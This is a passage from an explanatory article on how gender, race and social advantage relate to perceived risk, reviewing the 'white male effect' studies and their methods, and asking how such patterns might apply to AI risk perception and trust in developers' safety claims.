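# Demographic differences in perceived AI risk and trust in developers' safety claims

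## What does it mean to say that one group sees more risk than another?

Risk perception is people's judgement of how dangerous something is. Psychologists began studying it seriously in the 1960s and 1970s, when experts called nuclear power safe and much of the public did not believe them. They later found that perceptions also differ between demographic groups within the public. In 1994 the American researchers James Flynn, Paul Slovic and C. K. Mertz reported that white men rated many hazards lower than white women, non-white men and non-white women did, a result now called the white male effect. White men in the United States are an example of a socially advantaged group, meaning a group with more income, status, power or protection from harm than others in the same society. Which groups count as advantaged depends on the country and the measure.

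The pattern could extend to artificial intelligence in two ways. Advantaged groups might see less risk in AI, and they might be more likely to believe developers who say their systems are safe. Evidence on one doesn't settle the other, though people often present it as if it did.

### Measuring perceived risk

In survey research, perceived risk is the level of danger a person's answer expresses, regardless of the actual level. A group that gives higher ratings than another may be more or less accurate.

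The classic way to measure perceived risk, called the psychometric paradigm, is to collect ratings. McDaniels, Axelrod and Slovic (1995), who applied the method to environmental hazards, describe its steps. Researchers list hazards and write scales for qualities that might matter, such as how new a hazard is or how much control people have over it. They then have people rate every hazard on every scale and use statistics to find which qualities are correlated.

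*Perception of risk* (Slovic, 1987), the best-known account of research on how people judge hazards, reports that perceived risk rises with dread, unfamiliarity and lack of control, so a hazard that kills few people in an ordinary year can still be rated very risky. Nuclear power was the extreme case. In one early study, experts, students, members of the League of Women Voters and members of a local club rated thirty activities and technologies on nine qualities, and nuclear power scored at or near the bad end on all of them. The four groups described the hazards in much the same way, but experts and laypeople still disagreed about nuclear power, so groups that describe a hazard similarly may not agree on how dangerous it is.

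Brauner, Glawe and colleagues (2024), in *Mapping Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence*, took this approach to AI. They wrote 71 statements about what AI might do within ten years and showed a random 15 to each of 1,100 people in Germany, who rated how likely, personally risky and useful each one was, and how positive or negative it was overall. The average risk score was about +35 on a scale from −100 to +100, but scores varied widely. Misuse by criminals scored +68, the destruction of humanity +42, and a threat to the respondent's own professional future only +15. Which of two groups appears to see more risk could easily depend on which of these statements a pollster chooses.

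A high risk rating is also ambiguous, because it might mean that a respondent thinks an outcome is likely or that they think it would be terrible if it happened. The German respondents leaned towards thinking that AI would not destroy humanity (−20 for likelihood) but still rated the prospect as risky. Across all 71 statements, ratings of likelihood and risk were not significantly correlated.

Most polls are cruder than this. The Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation, regularly asks people whether they are more concerned than excited about AI, and *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (Park, 2026) reports that about half of Americans say they are. The question measures worry relative to enthusiasm, so someone who sees a small danger and no use for AI may well answer "concerned", while someone who sees a large danger and an even larger benefit may not.

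The same problem is clearer in questions about whether the risks outweigh the benefits. In an invented example, rich people rate the dangers of AI at 7 out of 10 and its benefits at 8, while poor people rate the dangers at 6 and the benefits at 3. Rich people would appear more alarmed on a question about danger alone, but poor people would on a question about whether the risks outweigh the benefits. In practice, people who see more risk tend to see less benefit (the correlation across respondents in the German study was −0.64), which makes such reversals rarer but doesn't rule them out.

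Surveys also measure expected impact, and the answers can depend on whether the question is about society or the respondent's own life. Pew Research Center (2026) surveyed 5,119 American adults in February 2026 about what AI would do to society and to them personally. According to Good Faith Media's *U.S. Adults Have Mixed Views of AI, Pew Study Finds* (2026), 40% expected a negative effect on society and 16% a positive one. For their own lives, the figures were 31% and 23%. Respondents were thus more pessimistic about society than about themselves. A group that feels well protected could agree with the rest of the country about AI's effect on society but differ about its effect on their own lives.

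People's use or acceptance of AI is a poor substitute for any of these measures. *The Gender Gap in AI* (Park, 2026) found that American men and women now use chatbots at similar rates, but women are more sceptical about what AI will do to their lives. *Americans Are Open to AI in Healthcare* (Pasquini, 2026) found that Americans are generally open to AI in medicine, for tasks from scheduling to diagnosis, as long as a human reviews the work. Yet 47% of respondents in the same survey expected AI to make the relationship between patients and doctors worse, while 10% expected it to make it better.

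### Four things people mean by trust

Institutional trust is the willingness to rely on an organisation, such as a company or a regulator, to handle a risk competently and honestly. In polls about AI, "trust" is a looser term that can refer to trust in an AI system's output, in the companies that build the systems, in the leaders of those companies, or in a particular claim that a system is safe.

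YouGov (2026), polling with *The Economist* in February, found that 58% of Americans trust AI not much or not at all, while 35% trust it a fair amount or more. Respondents could reasonably have taken the question to be about the accuracy of chatbots' output or about AI development as a whole. The Next Web's *Half of Americans now use AI chatbots* (2026) reports that in Pew's survey from the same month, 59% distrusted AI companies and 67% distrusted the government to regulate AI. Despite the similar figures, the people who distrust AI are not necessarily the people who distrust the companies. Someone can double-check everything a chatbot writes and still think its maker is honest, or rely on its answers every day and think its maker is dangerous.

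People's opinions of a company's leaders can also differ from their trust in the company. Chief executives give interviews, make predictions and pick fights, so a person may find one of them unbearable but still fully trust the firm's engineers. Other people admire a founder but doubt that the firm will hold out against commercial pressure.

A safety claim is a developer's public statement that its AI system is safe enough, or that its own safeguards and tests suffice. One example concerns Claude Mythos 5.2, which Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, released in November 2026. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that Mythos is the same underlying model as Fable, but Fable is open to everyone and has strong biology and cybersecurity safeguards, while organisations have to apply for access to Mythos. Anthropic judged that Mythos 5.2 had not crossed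 CB-2, its higher risk threshold for biology. MCNAIR reviewed Anthropic's evidence for the same claim about the previous model, Mythos 5.1. Its review describes the threshold as whether a model could stand in for the rare experts whom a well-funded team would otherwise need to make and use a novel chemical or biological weapon, and draws attention to how much the evidence depended on labour-intensive human testing.

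In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, the commentator Mowshowitz (2026) reviewed the system card, the safety document that accompanies a release, and concluded that he believed the claim about Mythos 5.2. The results he quoted are mixed. In one exercise, 13 of 16 participants said they could not have finished within 16 hours without the model, but no report from these exercises had yet scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. He thought it unlikely that a modest improvement had pushed the model past the threshold, though he doubted that the method would catch a real jump in advance.

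In the same post he flatly rejected another of Anthropic's judgements, that the model had not triggered a separate threshold for autonomy. He pointed to an estimate from METR, an independent evaluator, that AI was speeding up AI research inside the company by a factor of about 1.9. So one reader of one company's document believed one of its safety claims and disbelieved another. A survey question about "trust in AI companies" could not have detected that difference. Few people who answer such questions will have read a system card.

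Trust in developers does not always fall as perceived risk rises. Someone may think that AI could kill millions and still believe Anthropic's safety claims about a particular model. Someone else may regard the danger as a marketing story and trust the companies less for telling it. That sceptic would score low on both perceived risk and trust in a survey, whereas older research would lead us to expect people who perceive little risk to have high trust.

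### Why two gaps do not make a white male effect

Suppose a poll finds that women see more risk in AI than men, and that non-white people see more than white people. White men might be the unusual group, but these two findings don't prove it. The table gives three sets of invented averages on a scale from 0 to 10, where a higher number means more perceived risk. All four groups are the same size.

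| Invented averages | White men stand apart | Two separate gaps | Non-white women stand apart |
|---|---|---|---|
| White men | 4 | 4.5 | 5 |
| White women | 6 | 5.5 | 5 |
| Non-white men | 6 | 5.5 | 5 |
| Non-white women | 6 | 6.5 | 7 |
| **All men / all women** | 5 / 6 | 5 / 6 | 5 / 6 |
| **All white / all non-white** | 5 / 6 | 5 / 6 | 5 / 6 |

The bottom two rows are the same in every case. A pollster who published only those rows would always report a one-point gender gap and a one-point race gap, so readers could not tell which case was the real one.

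In the column where white men stand apart, the gender gap is two points among white people and zero among everyone else. This is an interaction, meaning that the size of one group difference depends on another trait. Subtracting one gender gap from the other measures the interaction, which is 2 − 0 = 2 here and 1 − 1 = 0 in the column with two separate gaps. In the column with two separate gaps, men score one point lower than women whatever their race, and white people score one point lower than non-white people whatever their gender. White men therefore score lowest, but the two gaps fully account for their score, so calling it a white male effect would be imprecise. In the last column, white men score the same as white women and non-white men, and the group whose score needs explaining is non-white women.

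Readers need all four averages, but pollsters often don't publish them, partly because the subgroups are small. A poll of 1,000 Americans may include only about 200 non-white men, and a percentage based on 200 people has a margin of error of roughly 7 points. The difference between two gaps is even less certain because it combines the errors in all four averages.

### What controls do

A gap between two groups can partly reflect other differences between them. If the women in a sample are older than the men, and older people see more risk, then age explains some of the gender gap. Researchers can adjust for this with statistical controls, which in effect compare women with men of the same age or education to see whether a difference remains.

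In a real example from Brauner and colleagues, women gave AI a slightly lower overall valuation than men did when the calculation included only age and gender (the coefficient was −0.068, where zero means no difference). The researchers then added technology readiness and "AI readiness", a set of questions about how well people feel they understand AI and can use it. This changed the gender coefficient to +0.021, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. Older people saw more risk in AI, and that coefficient fell from 0.198 to 0.159 with the same additions but stayed statistically significant.

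This effect was tiny to begin with. Age and gender together accounted for under 3% of the variation in people's overall valuations, and the simple correlations in the same paper show no significant link with gender. Gender also did not predict *perceived risk*, even before controls were added. The same data from 1,100 Germans could be reported as either "women are more negative about AI" or "no gender gap in AI risk".

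Although the gap disappeared once controls were added, the women in the sample were still, on average, marginally more negative about AI. The controls suggest that AI readiness may account for this, since women reported lower readiness and people with lower readiness were more negative. But the causation could run the other way, with people who dislike AI not bothering to learn about it. The gap before controls shows whether a group sees more risk, while controls can help explain why, though they help less when the control variable partly measures attitudes towards AI.

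Adding controls does not test for an interaction. A statistical model that includes gender and race only as separate traits estimates the same gender gap for every racial group. To find out whether white men differ from other groups beyond the separate effects of gender and race, a researcher has to add a term for being both white and male.

### People who are not sure

Surveys usually report differences between groups as percentage-point gaps. If 43% of one group and 36% of another give the same answer, the gap is 7 points. These gaps are misleading when one group says "not sure" more often than the other.

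| Invented answers | High risk | Low risk | Not sure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 45% | 45% | 10% |
| Women | 45% | 30% | 25% |

Equal shares of men and women answered "high risk", but the share answering "low risk" was 15 points higher among men. Both comparisons are accurate but misleading, and counting only people who gave an opinion corrects them. On that basis, 45 out of 90 men (50%) and 45 out of 75 women (60%) see high risk. The gap is now 10 points in either column.

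YouGov's 58% and 35% add up to 93%, so 62% of the people who took a side had little or no trust in AI. Deciding who has no opinion is harder. In Pew's question about society, the 16% and the 40% leave 44% unaccounted for. Some of those people may expect good and bad effects equally, which is an opinion, so they have to stay in the denominator.

The response options offered can also change a group's rate of "not sure" from one question to the next, even if no one has changed their mind. According to Pew Research Center's *American Trends Panel Wave 187* (2026), the technical record of the February survey, some questions offered "not sure" as an explicit option and others did not. When it wasn't offered, Pew counted telephone respondents who said they didn't know as "no answer," along with refusals and online respondents who skipped the question.

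The correction assumes that people who were unsure would have split the same way as those who answered. If unsure women lean towards worry, 60% is too low. When a pollster leaves out the "not sure" figures for each group, nobody can make the correction, and a gap of three or four points could just be a difference in how willing people were to answer.

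## What did the original studies of the "white male effect" find?

By the early 1990s, several dozen studies had found that men rated hazards lower than women did. Researchers knew much less about race, although Savage had found in 1993 that Black Americans felt more threatened than white Americans by plane crashes, house fires, car accidents and stomach cancer. Flynn, Slovic and Mertz (1994), in *Gender, Race, and Perception of Environmental Health Risks*, compared white men, white women, non-white men and non-white women. Slovic recalled in Science News' *Risky Business* that they just happened to break the results down this way, and the pattern "kind of leapt out at us". Patterns that researchers didn't predict are more likely to be flukes, so it matters that a second survey later looked for this one.

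### Four groups and 25 hazards

Between November 1992 and January 1993, interviewers surveyed a random national sample of 1,512 English-speaking Americans by telephone, with a response rate of 50.7%. Respondents rated how much of a health risk each of 25 hazards posed to the American public, from 1 ("almost no health risk") to 4 ("high health risk"). The hazards included technologies such as nuclear power, habits such as smoking, and environmental conditions such as radon. Each person's score on the "hazard index" was the average of their 25 ratings.

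Of the respondents who gave their race or ethnicity, 1,275 were white and 214 were not. The researchers pooled the 214 into one non-white group of 113 Black, 58 Hispanic, 28 American Indian and 15 Asian people. They suspected that interviewing only English speakers had made this group more similar to the white respondents than non-white Americans as a whole were. If so, the survey understated the difference between white and non-white Americans.

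White men averaged 2.8 on the hazard index, white women and non-white men each averaged 3.1, and non-white women averaged 3.3. The index gaps in the table are calculated from these rounded averages. The researchers also compared the groups on each hazard separately and counted the statistically significant differences.

| Groups compared | Gap on the index | Hazards with a significant difference (of 25) |
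|---|---|---|
| White men and white women | 0.3 | 25 |
| White men and non-white women | 0.5 | 25 |
| White men and non-white men | 0.3 | 20 |
| White women and non-white women | 0.2 | 10 |
| Non-white men and non-white women | 0.2 | 1 |

White men had the lowest average risk rating by a clear margin. Non-white men and women differed significantly on only one hazard, stress, which the women rated higher. Flynn and colleagues concluded that the gender gap among white people did not exist among non-white people. They took this as evidence against biological explanations, which should apply regardless of race.

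The survey included too few non-white respondents to support so strong a conclusion. It had 616 white men and 659 white women but only 97 non-white men and 117 non-white women, and small samples make real differences hard to detect. A gender gap among the non-white respondents had to be about two and a half times as large as one among the white respondents to be significant on the same test. Non-white women were about as far above non-white men on the index as they were above white women, but they differed significantly from non-white men on only one hazard and from white women on ten.

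The gender gap on the index was about 0.3 among white people and 0.2 among non-white people. The difference between those gaps, the interaction, is only about 0.1 on a scale from 1 to 4, and because the averages are rounded to one decimal place, it could be zero or two or three times as large. White men did stand out, but much of their difference from the other groups is what one would expect if being male and being white each lowered ratings separately. Flynn and colleagues did not report a direct test of the interaction.

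More than half of white men rated smoking, street drugs and AIDS as high risks, and 49% said the same of nuclear waste. But for each of the 25 hazards, they were less likely than everyone else to give that rating. The difference was especially large for suntanning, stress, nuclear power plants, nuclear waste, alcohol and ozone depletion, so it wasn't specific to technology. It was smallest for medical X-rays and video display terminals (the computer screens of the time), which only 5% and 8% of white men rated as high risks.

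### Did income, education or politics explain the gap?

White men in the United States had higher incomes on average than the other groups, and perhaps richer people of any race or gender see less risk. Margo Wilson, a psychologist at McMaster University, similarly said in Science News that differences in education or wealth might explain why white and non-white men answered differently.

Flynn and colleagues controlled for education, income, age, political orientation, having children at home, how much control people felt they had over risks to their health, and how important they thought high technology was to society. Gender, race and being a white man all remained highly significant predictors of the hazard index. The coefficient for being a white man had a magnitude of 0.33 without controls and 0.31 with them. For race, the magnitudes were 0.18 and 0.15.

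Two of the controls were themselves attitudes towards risk and technology, which makes this evidence stronger. Controlling for such attitudes can remove part of a real group difference, but here the difference barely changed. White men still rated hazards as less risky than other people with the same income, schooling and politics did.

The regressions did not control for trust, so they cannot show whether it accounts for any of the gap. The paper's abstract nevertheless lists trust, along with power, status and alienation, as a strong influence on how people perceive risk. The researchers wrote that their data didn't let them fully test the social explanations they favoured.

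### Removing the lowest-scoring white men

In the most cited part of the study, Flynn and colleagues examined which white men accounted for the group's low average. White men made up about two-thirds of the lowest quarter of the hazard index, but other white men had high scores.

The researchers ranked the 616 white men by score and removed them one at a time, starting with the lowest, until the average of those who remained equalled the average of everyone else in the sample. That comparison group was the 873 women and non-white men. The researchers removed 246 white men, leaving 370.

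That is 40% of the white men in the survey, but later papers give lower figures. Finucane and colleagues (2000), in *Gender, race, and perceived risk*, attributed the 1994 result to 30% of white men, and a later working paper, *Gender, Race, and Risk Perception*, gives "around one-third". The abstract of the published article by Flynn and colleagues gives the same totals of 1,275 white and 214 non-white respondents, so a change in the sample before publication doesn't explain the discrepancy. The lower figures might reflect a stricter cut-off for a very low score, but the rule described above gives 40%.

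The bigger problem is that *Gender, Race, and Risk Perception* concludes from this exercise that a "discrete class" of highly sceptical white men accounts for the race and gender differences, as if the other 60% were no different from anyone else. Removing enough of the lowest scorers from any group with a low average will raise the average of the rest to match that of a higher-scoring group. If you removed enough of the shortest women from a sample, the remaining women would be as tall on average as the men, but this wouldn't show that a discrete class of short women causes the height gap.

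A rough calculation shows that the figure of 246 is weak evidence of a special subgroup among white men. A coefficient of 0.33 implies that white men's scores averaged about 0.7 standard deviations below everyone else's (a standard deviation measures how widely scores are spread within a group). Suppose that white men's scores followed a bell curve just like everyone else's but 0.7 standard deviations lower, with no special subgroup. A researcher would then have to remove about 44% of white men to equalise the averages, which is close to the 40% that Flynn and colleagues had to remove.

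The result is about what we'd expect if white men in general rated hazards somewhat lower. It doesn't rule out a distinct subgroup, but a separate cluster of white men at the low end of the index would be better evidence for one, and the paper doesn't report such a cluster.

The paper gives enough information to work out how common very low scores were in each group. Besides the 246 white men, 124 other people scored below the highest-scoring of those men. These 370 people were about a quarter of the sample.

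| Group | Number with very low scores | Share of the group |
|---|---|---|
| White men | 246 of 616 | 40% |
| White women | 101 of 659 | 15% |
| Non-white men | 16 of 97 | 16% |
| Non-white women | 7 of 117 | 6% |

White men were far more likely than anyone else to have a very low score, though most of them didn't. The size of the interaction between race and gender depends on how the gender gap is measured. The gap was 25 percentage points among white people and about 10 among non-white people, which looks like a large interaction. But there is almost no interaction when the gap is measured as a ratio, since men were 2.6 times as likely as women to have a very low score among white people and 2.8 times as likely among non-white people.

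### Who were the 246 men?

Flynn and colleagues compared the 246 men with the other 1,243 people in the sample, including the remaining 370 white men. They found no difference in age, but the 246 were richer, better educated, more conservative and more trusting. The table shows some of the differences, all significant at the 1% level.

| | The 246 white men | Everyone else |
|---|---|---|
| Have a college or postgraduate degree | 42.7% | 26.3% |
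| Have a household income above $50,000 | 32.1% | 21.0% |
| Are politically conservative | 48.0% | 33.2% |
| Trust the experts and engineers who build, run and regulate nuclear plants | 62.6% | 39.7% |
| Trust government and industry to manage the risks of technology | 48.0% | 31.1% |
| Accept imposing very small risks on people without their consent | 31.7% | 20.8% |
| Disagree that local residents should be able to close a badly run nuclear plant | 50.4% | 25.1% |
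| Disagree that the public should vote on issues such as nuclear power | 28.5% | 16.7% |

The 246 also differed on questions with no obvious connection to hazards. They were more likely to support the death penalty (88.2% versus 70.5%) and to agree that the country had gone too far in pushing equal rights (42.7% versus 30.9%). These answers encouraged later researchers to look for an explanation in people's broader values.

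Flynn and colleagues described the 246 men as trusting institutions and reluctant to give citizens power over decisions about risk. The men held these views more often than everyone else did, but the description is misleading because most of the men did not hold them. Fewer than half trusted government and industry to manage technological risks, and fewer than three in ten rejected public votes. Most had no degree, and most did not describe themselves as conservative.

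The two trust questions were also too broad to measure trust in companies alone. One covered government and industry together, so somebody who trusted regulators but not companies had no good way to answer it. The other grouped the people who build and operate nuclear plants with the people who regulate them. Neither question measured whether respondents believed a particular safety claim.

### Did white men trust more, or did people who saw little risk?

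Flynn and colleagues chose the 246 white men for their low risk scores, so the group's trust in experts and industry may reflect that selection rather than race and gender. If people who see little danger in nuclear power tend to trust those who run it, whatever their race or gender, then any group chosen for low scores would look trusting. A group of low-scoring Black women might have looked just as trusting. The subgroup's education and politics may also reflect how it was selected.

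A fairer comparison would be between the 246 white men and the 124 women and non-white men whose scores fell in the same range. If the white men still trusted experts more, their trust would be related to being white men and not only to seeing little risk. Flynn and colleagues didn't make this comparison. They counted the 124 as part of "everyone else", where people with higher scores outnumbered them nine to one.

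The published percentages aren't enough to settle the matter either. If the 124 trusted nuclear experts as much as the 246 did, at 62.6%, the remaining 1,119 people must have averaged about 37% to produce the reported 39.7% for everyone outside the 246. If the 124 were no more trusting than the 1,119, both groups would have averaged 39.7%. Both cases are plausible, and they would lead to opposite conclusions about whether being a white man had anything to do with trust.

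Comparing all 616 white men with all the other respondents would avoid the selection problem, because no one would be selected for a low score. The paper doesn't report this comparison for trust, but the gap would probably have been much smaller than the 23 points in the table. If the 370 white men outside the subgroup answered like the rest of "everyone else", about 49% of all white men trusted nuclear experts, compared with about 40% of other people. The 370 may have been more or less trusting than that, so the 9-point gap is only an illustration.

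Rivers, Arvai and Slovic (2010), in *Beyond a Simple Case of Black and White*, surveyed African Americans and looked for people who, like the low-scoring white men, trusted experts and authority, were better educated than average, and were conservative. According to Greater Diversity's *Beyond Black and White*, these people did not see risks the way the white men did. That is evidence that these traits don't produce low perceived risk in everyone who has them, and it suggests that the link between trust and perceived risk may be weaker among Black Americans. It doesn't answer the question about the 124, though, because the study started with people who trusted experts and measured how much risk they saw, while the 1994 study started with people who saw little risk and measured their trust.

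The 1994 study is good evidence that white men perceived less risk than other Americans, but much weaker evidence that they trusted experts and industry more.

### The second survey

Melissa Finucane, a colleague of Slovic's at the research firm Decision Research, led the attempt to reproduce the effect. Her team interviewed 1,204 American adults and, as Science News reports, sampled non-white Americans more broadly than the first survey had. Respondents could identify themselves as white, Hispanic, Black, Asian, American Indian or multiracial.

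Respondents to the new survey also rated 13 activities and technologies as threats to themselves and their families, and 27 hazards as threats to the American public. The 1994 ratings had covered only threats to the public. Flynn and colleagues had suspected that this understated the differences between white and non-white people, because 45% of white respondents said there were serious environmental health problems where they lived, and the share of non-white respondents who said so was about 20 points higher.

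Finucane and colleagues looked specifically for the pattern and again found that white men judged risks differently from other groups. Women gave higher risk ratings than men, and non-white people gave higher ratings than white people, on all 13 questions about themselves and their families and on nearly all of the 27 questions about the public.

Wilson argued that men and women might react differently to the mention of their family in the personal questions, so some of the gender gap might reflect how they understood those questions. That could have inflated the gap on the 13 personal items, but it can't explain why women also gave higher ratings to most of the hazards on the public list, where the question didn't mention families.

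The second survey, by Finucane and colleagues, found that white men differed from other respondents in their attitudes on trust, worldviews and the stigma attached to risky things and places. This is better evidence of a difference in trust than the answers of the 246, because it concerns white men in general rather than a group picked for low risk scores. It still doesn't show whether white men trusted more than women and non-white men who saw equally little risk.

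White men were also significantly more likely to disagree that they had little control over risks to their health. In the first survey, 73.6% of the 246 men had disagreed, compared with 63.1% of everyone else. Finucane suggested that white men's sense of power and control might partly explain their lower ratings.

The researchers concluded that the distinction between white men and everyone else was more complex than the 1994 study had suggested. For example, *Gender, Race, and Risk Perception* notes that within the pooled non-white category, Asian men perceived certain risks much as white men did. The first survey could hardly have detected this because it included only eight Asian men.

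## Why would social advantage lower perceived risk?

Flynn and colleagues suspected that white men saw less danger in technology because they ran and profited from so much of it. Other researchers have since attributed the difference to cultural values, trust in institutions, scientific knowledge or biology. Any of these explanations could account for why a rich white engineer isn't worried about nuclear waste. They lead to different predictions about other people and other hazards, so researchers have looked for evidence there.

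### Power and vulnerability

Social advantage would lower perceived risk if people judge a hazard by how much they control it, benefit from it and are exposed to it. For example, the owner of a chemical plant, who decides how it operates, collects the profits and can afford to live far away, would see less danger than a tenant next to the fence who breathes the fumes and has no say. If this explanation is right, the gap between groups should shrink among people who feel equally vulnerable, and it should be widest for hazards that some people impose on others.

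Satterfield, Mertz and Slovic (2004), in *Discrimination, Vulnerability, and Justice in the Face of Risk*, tested this using the same survey as Finucane and colleagues, so their results don't independently confirm the white male effect. They analysed answers from 1,192 people, 520 of them non-white, who rated the risk that 19 hazards posed to the American public.

Each respondent received two scores from 1 to 4. The vulnerability score combined six questions about discrimination, a sense that one's world is falling apart, economic growth, control over health risks, personal health and medical care. The environmental justice score combined four questions about whether polluters burden minority communities more than others and whether the government should step in.

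| | White men | White women | Non-white men | Non-white women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Often feel discriminated against | 18.0% | 20.9% | 49.4% | 50.6% |
| Say people like them aren't benefiting from economic growth | 29.4% | 41.3% | 43.7% | 54.6% |
| Say they have very little control over risks to their health | 16.3% | 19.1% | 31.4% | 29.5% |
| Average vulnerability score | 1.96 | 2.05 | 2.24 | 2.30 |
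| Average environmental justice score | 2.58 | 2.64 | 2.88 | 2.96 |

The researchers then checked how much of the race and gender gaps remained among people with similar scores. The next table gives standardised coefficients, which show how many standard deviations perceived risk changes when a trait rises by one standard deviation and the other traits in the column stay the same.

| | Gender and race only | Adding the two scores | Also adding education, income, politics, age and churchgoing |
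|---|---|---|---|
| Being a woman | 0.28 | 0.24 | 0.22 |
| Being white | −0.22 | −0.10 | −0.09 |
| Vulnerability | | 0.27 | 0.20 |
| Environmental justice beliefs | | 0.18 | 0.19 |

The two scores account for more than half of the race gap but only about a seventh of the gender gap. White women saw more risk than white men, but the two groups' scores were so close that they could hardly have explained more of the gender gap. At least by these questions, white women didn't feel much more vulnerable than white men. Satterfield and colleagues acknowledged that the gender gap remained largely unexplained.

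Income had almost no effect of its own on perceived risk (−0.01), which counts against the idea that having more money makes people less worried. But the vulnerability score included a question about who benefits from the economy, so it may have captured some of the effect of being poor. People with more education did perceive less risk (−0.18).

White men who scored high on both vulnerability and environmental justice rated hazards much as everyone else did. The power explanation predicts this, but the group included only 34 men, and the researchers called the result suggestive.

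A bigger worry is that some of the questions come close to measuring perceived risk itself. Anyone who says they have very little control over risks to their health has more or less said that they feel at risk. Causation could also run from perceived risk to the justice score, since people who think chemical plants are dangerous have more reason to want limits on where companies build them.

The differences between hazards are better evidence, because a generally gloomy person should rate every hazard as high risk. People who often felt discriminated against rated all 19 hazards higher, but the difference was largest for environmental health hazards such as stored nuclear waste, chemical manufacturing and lead. It was small for cars, sexual partners and most natural disasters. This roughly fits the idea that people resent dangers that others impose on them. Radon and asteroids are exceptions.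 Both occur naturally, but radon produced one of the largest differences, and the difference for asteroids was larger than for most natural disasters.

Actual exposure to hazards may matter as well as feeling vulnerable. Satterfield and colleagues cite work by Greenberg and Schneider, who found that men in neighbourhoods with several hazards close by were as likely as women to feel threatened. If that result holds generally, part of the gender gap elsewhere may come from men who have never lived near a hazard.

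### Defending one's own way of life

In 1982, the anthropologist Mary Douglas and the political scientist Aaron Wildavsky proposed that people's values influence which dangers they believe in. Their cultural theory of risk sorts values along two scales. The first, from hierarchical to egalitarian, measures how far people think rank, sex or family background should decide who does what. The second, from individualist to communitarian, measures whether they think people should fend for themselves or depend on one another.

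In this theory, hierarchical people see a warning about pollution as an accusation against the people in charge, and individualists see it as an excuse to regulate markets. Egalitarian communitarians already blame commerce for inequality, so they readily believe that it also causes dangerous pollution.

Kahan, Braman and colleagues (2007), in *Culture and Identity-Protective Cognition*, combined this theory with psychological research on how group loyalties affect reasoning. Suppose a man owes his standing among his friends to a career in the oil business. If everybody accepted that oil was dangerous, the government might restrict it and his neighbours might think less of him. He therefore has a motive to doubt the evidence, whether or not he is aware of it, and doubting it for this reason is called identity-protective cognition.

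Kahan, a law professor at Yale, and his colleagues predicted that white men with hierarchical and individualist values would dismiss environmental risks and the dangers of guns. They expected other groups to be sceptical of dangers involving things that mattered to those groups' own standing.

*Gender, Race, and Risk Perception*, the 2005 working paper that became this article, gives detailed results from a telephone survey of 1,844 American adults in the summer of 2004. The researchers interviewed extra Black respondents to compare them with white respondents. Each value scale had sixteen statements, and the researchers split both scales at the median to form four groups. Hierarchical individualists made up 49% of white men, 31% of white women, 8% of Black men and 11% of Black women.

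The table shows average concern about environmental risks, which the survey measured with questions on nuclear power, global warming and pollution. Higher numbers mean more concern.

| | Hierarchical individualists | Hierarchical communitarians | Egalitarian individualists | Egalitarian communitarians |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White men | 2.61 | 2.80 | 3.10 | 3.23 |
| White women | 2.90 | 3.07 | 3.28 | 3.35 |
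| Black men | 3.21 | 3.33 | 3.25 | 3.38 |
| Black women | 3.31 | 3.27 | 3.30 | 3.34 |

White men's scores varied widely with their values. White men in the first column scored 0.62 lower than those in the last, a wider gap than between white men overall and any other group in the survey. White women scored 0.29 higher than white men among hierarchical individualists, but among egalitarian communitarians the difference was 0.12 and not statistically significant.

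These figures don't fully support a later claim by the Cultural Cognition Project, Kahan's research group, that there was no white male effect among people in the other three columns. White men had the lowest average in every column, and the gap between white men and white women was statistically significant in three of the four. Hierarchical communitarian white men scored significantly lower than all three other groups with the same values.

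In the regressions, too, adding the value scales reduced the effect of being a woman but did not eliminate it. Among people of similar age, income, education, politics and thrill-seeking, the coefficient fell from 0.14 to 0.11. The coefficient for being Black fell from 0.05 to 0.02 and was no longer significant.

The researchers made the gender gap disappear by replacing the value scales with a marker for being a white hierarchical man. The coefficient for being a woman fell to 0.03, and they concluded that white hierarchical men accounted for the entire difference. But this model compares all women, including hierarchical ones, with a group of men who are mostly egalitarian. Hierarchical women report less environmental risk than egalitarian women do, so including them pulls the women's average down towards the men's and biases the comparison in favour of the researchers' conclusion.

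In a more convincing, direct test of the interaction, the gap between men and women widened significantly as their values became more hierarchical. So values affect the size of the gender gap, even if they don't explain all of it. The survey is less informative about Black hierarchical individualists because, judging by the percentages, it included only about a dozen Black men with those values.

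The values also overlap somewhat with the groups they are supposed to explain. The hierarchy scale includes statements about equal rights and traditional family roles. White men who think equality has gone too far may be expressing a view about their own position, so hierarchical values could partly result from social advantage. The power explanation and the identity explanation would then describe different steps of the same process.

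### Dangers that other people dismissed

The survey found a large gender gap in concern about guns among white hierarchical individualists, with women scoring 2.42 and men 2.05. White egalitarian communitarians had almost no gap (3.06 and 3.05). White men in that group were significantly more worried about guns than Black men with the same values, who scored 2.73. The gun score included opinions on gun control as well as how dangerous people thought guns were, so it probably exaggerates how strongly values affect perceived risk.

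The gun debate also involves competing claims of danger. People who favour gun control fear accidents and crime, while opponents fear that strict laws will leave them defenceless. Hierarchical individualists dismissed the danger of accidents and crime, and egalitarian communitarians tended to dismiss the danger of being left defenceless. A survey that asked about only one of these dangers could make the group that dismissed it look reckless.

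The roles reversed more plainly on abortion, where egalitarians were more sceptical of the risk. Asked how far they agreed that women who have abortions put their health in danger, egalitarian individualists averaged 2.40 and egalitarian communitarians 2.47, compared with 2.73 for hierarchical individualists and 2.93 for hierarchical communitarians. Kahan and his colleagues had predicted this, arguing that hierarchical women gain status from motherhood and so have the most to lose from the acceptance of abortion. White hierarchical women did rate the danger higher than white hierarchical men.

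Two of the abortion results fit less well. White men saw the least danger on average of the four race and gender groups, although they were the most hierarchical group and hierarchical people generally saw more danger. Black respondents also saw more danger than white respondents with similar values. The coefficient for being Black was 0.16 before the researchers added the value scales and 0.17 afterwards. They suggested that some Black Americans affirm traditional family values to counter racist stereotypes, but they proposed this after seeing the data and called it conjectural.

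In a national sample of 800 Americans, the Cultural Cognition Project (2012) found that white men gave higher ratings than other people to the risk that high business taxes pose to "human health, safety, or prosperity". White hierarchical individualist men again accounted for the difference. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that white men are simply fearless. But a person could give a high rating just because they think taxes slow the economy, which is a more ordinary political opinion than a fear of radiation.

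McCright and Dunlap (2013), in *Bringing Ideology In*, studied conservative white men's worry about environmental problems, using political ideology instead of cultural values. They added system justification, a tendency to defend the existing social order, to identity protection, which is defending the standing of one's own group. The Cultural Cognition Project pointed out that the two motives could be rivals. They coincide when an executive defends the oil industry, but they might not when a technology enriches one elite while disrupting everyone else's work.

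### Trust, and which way it runs

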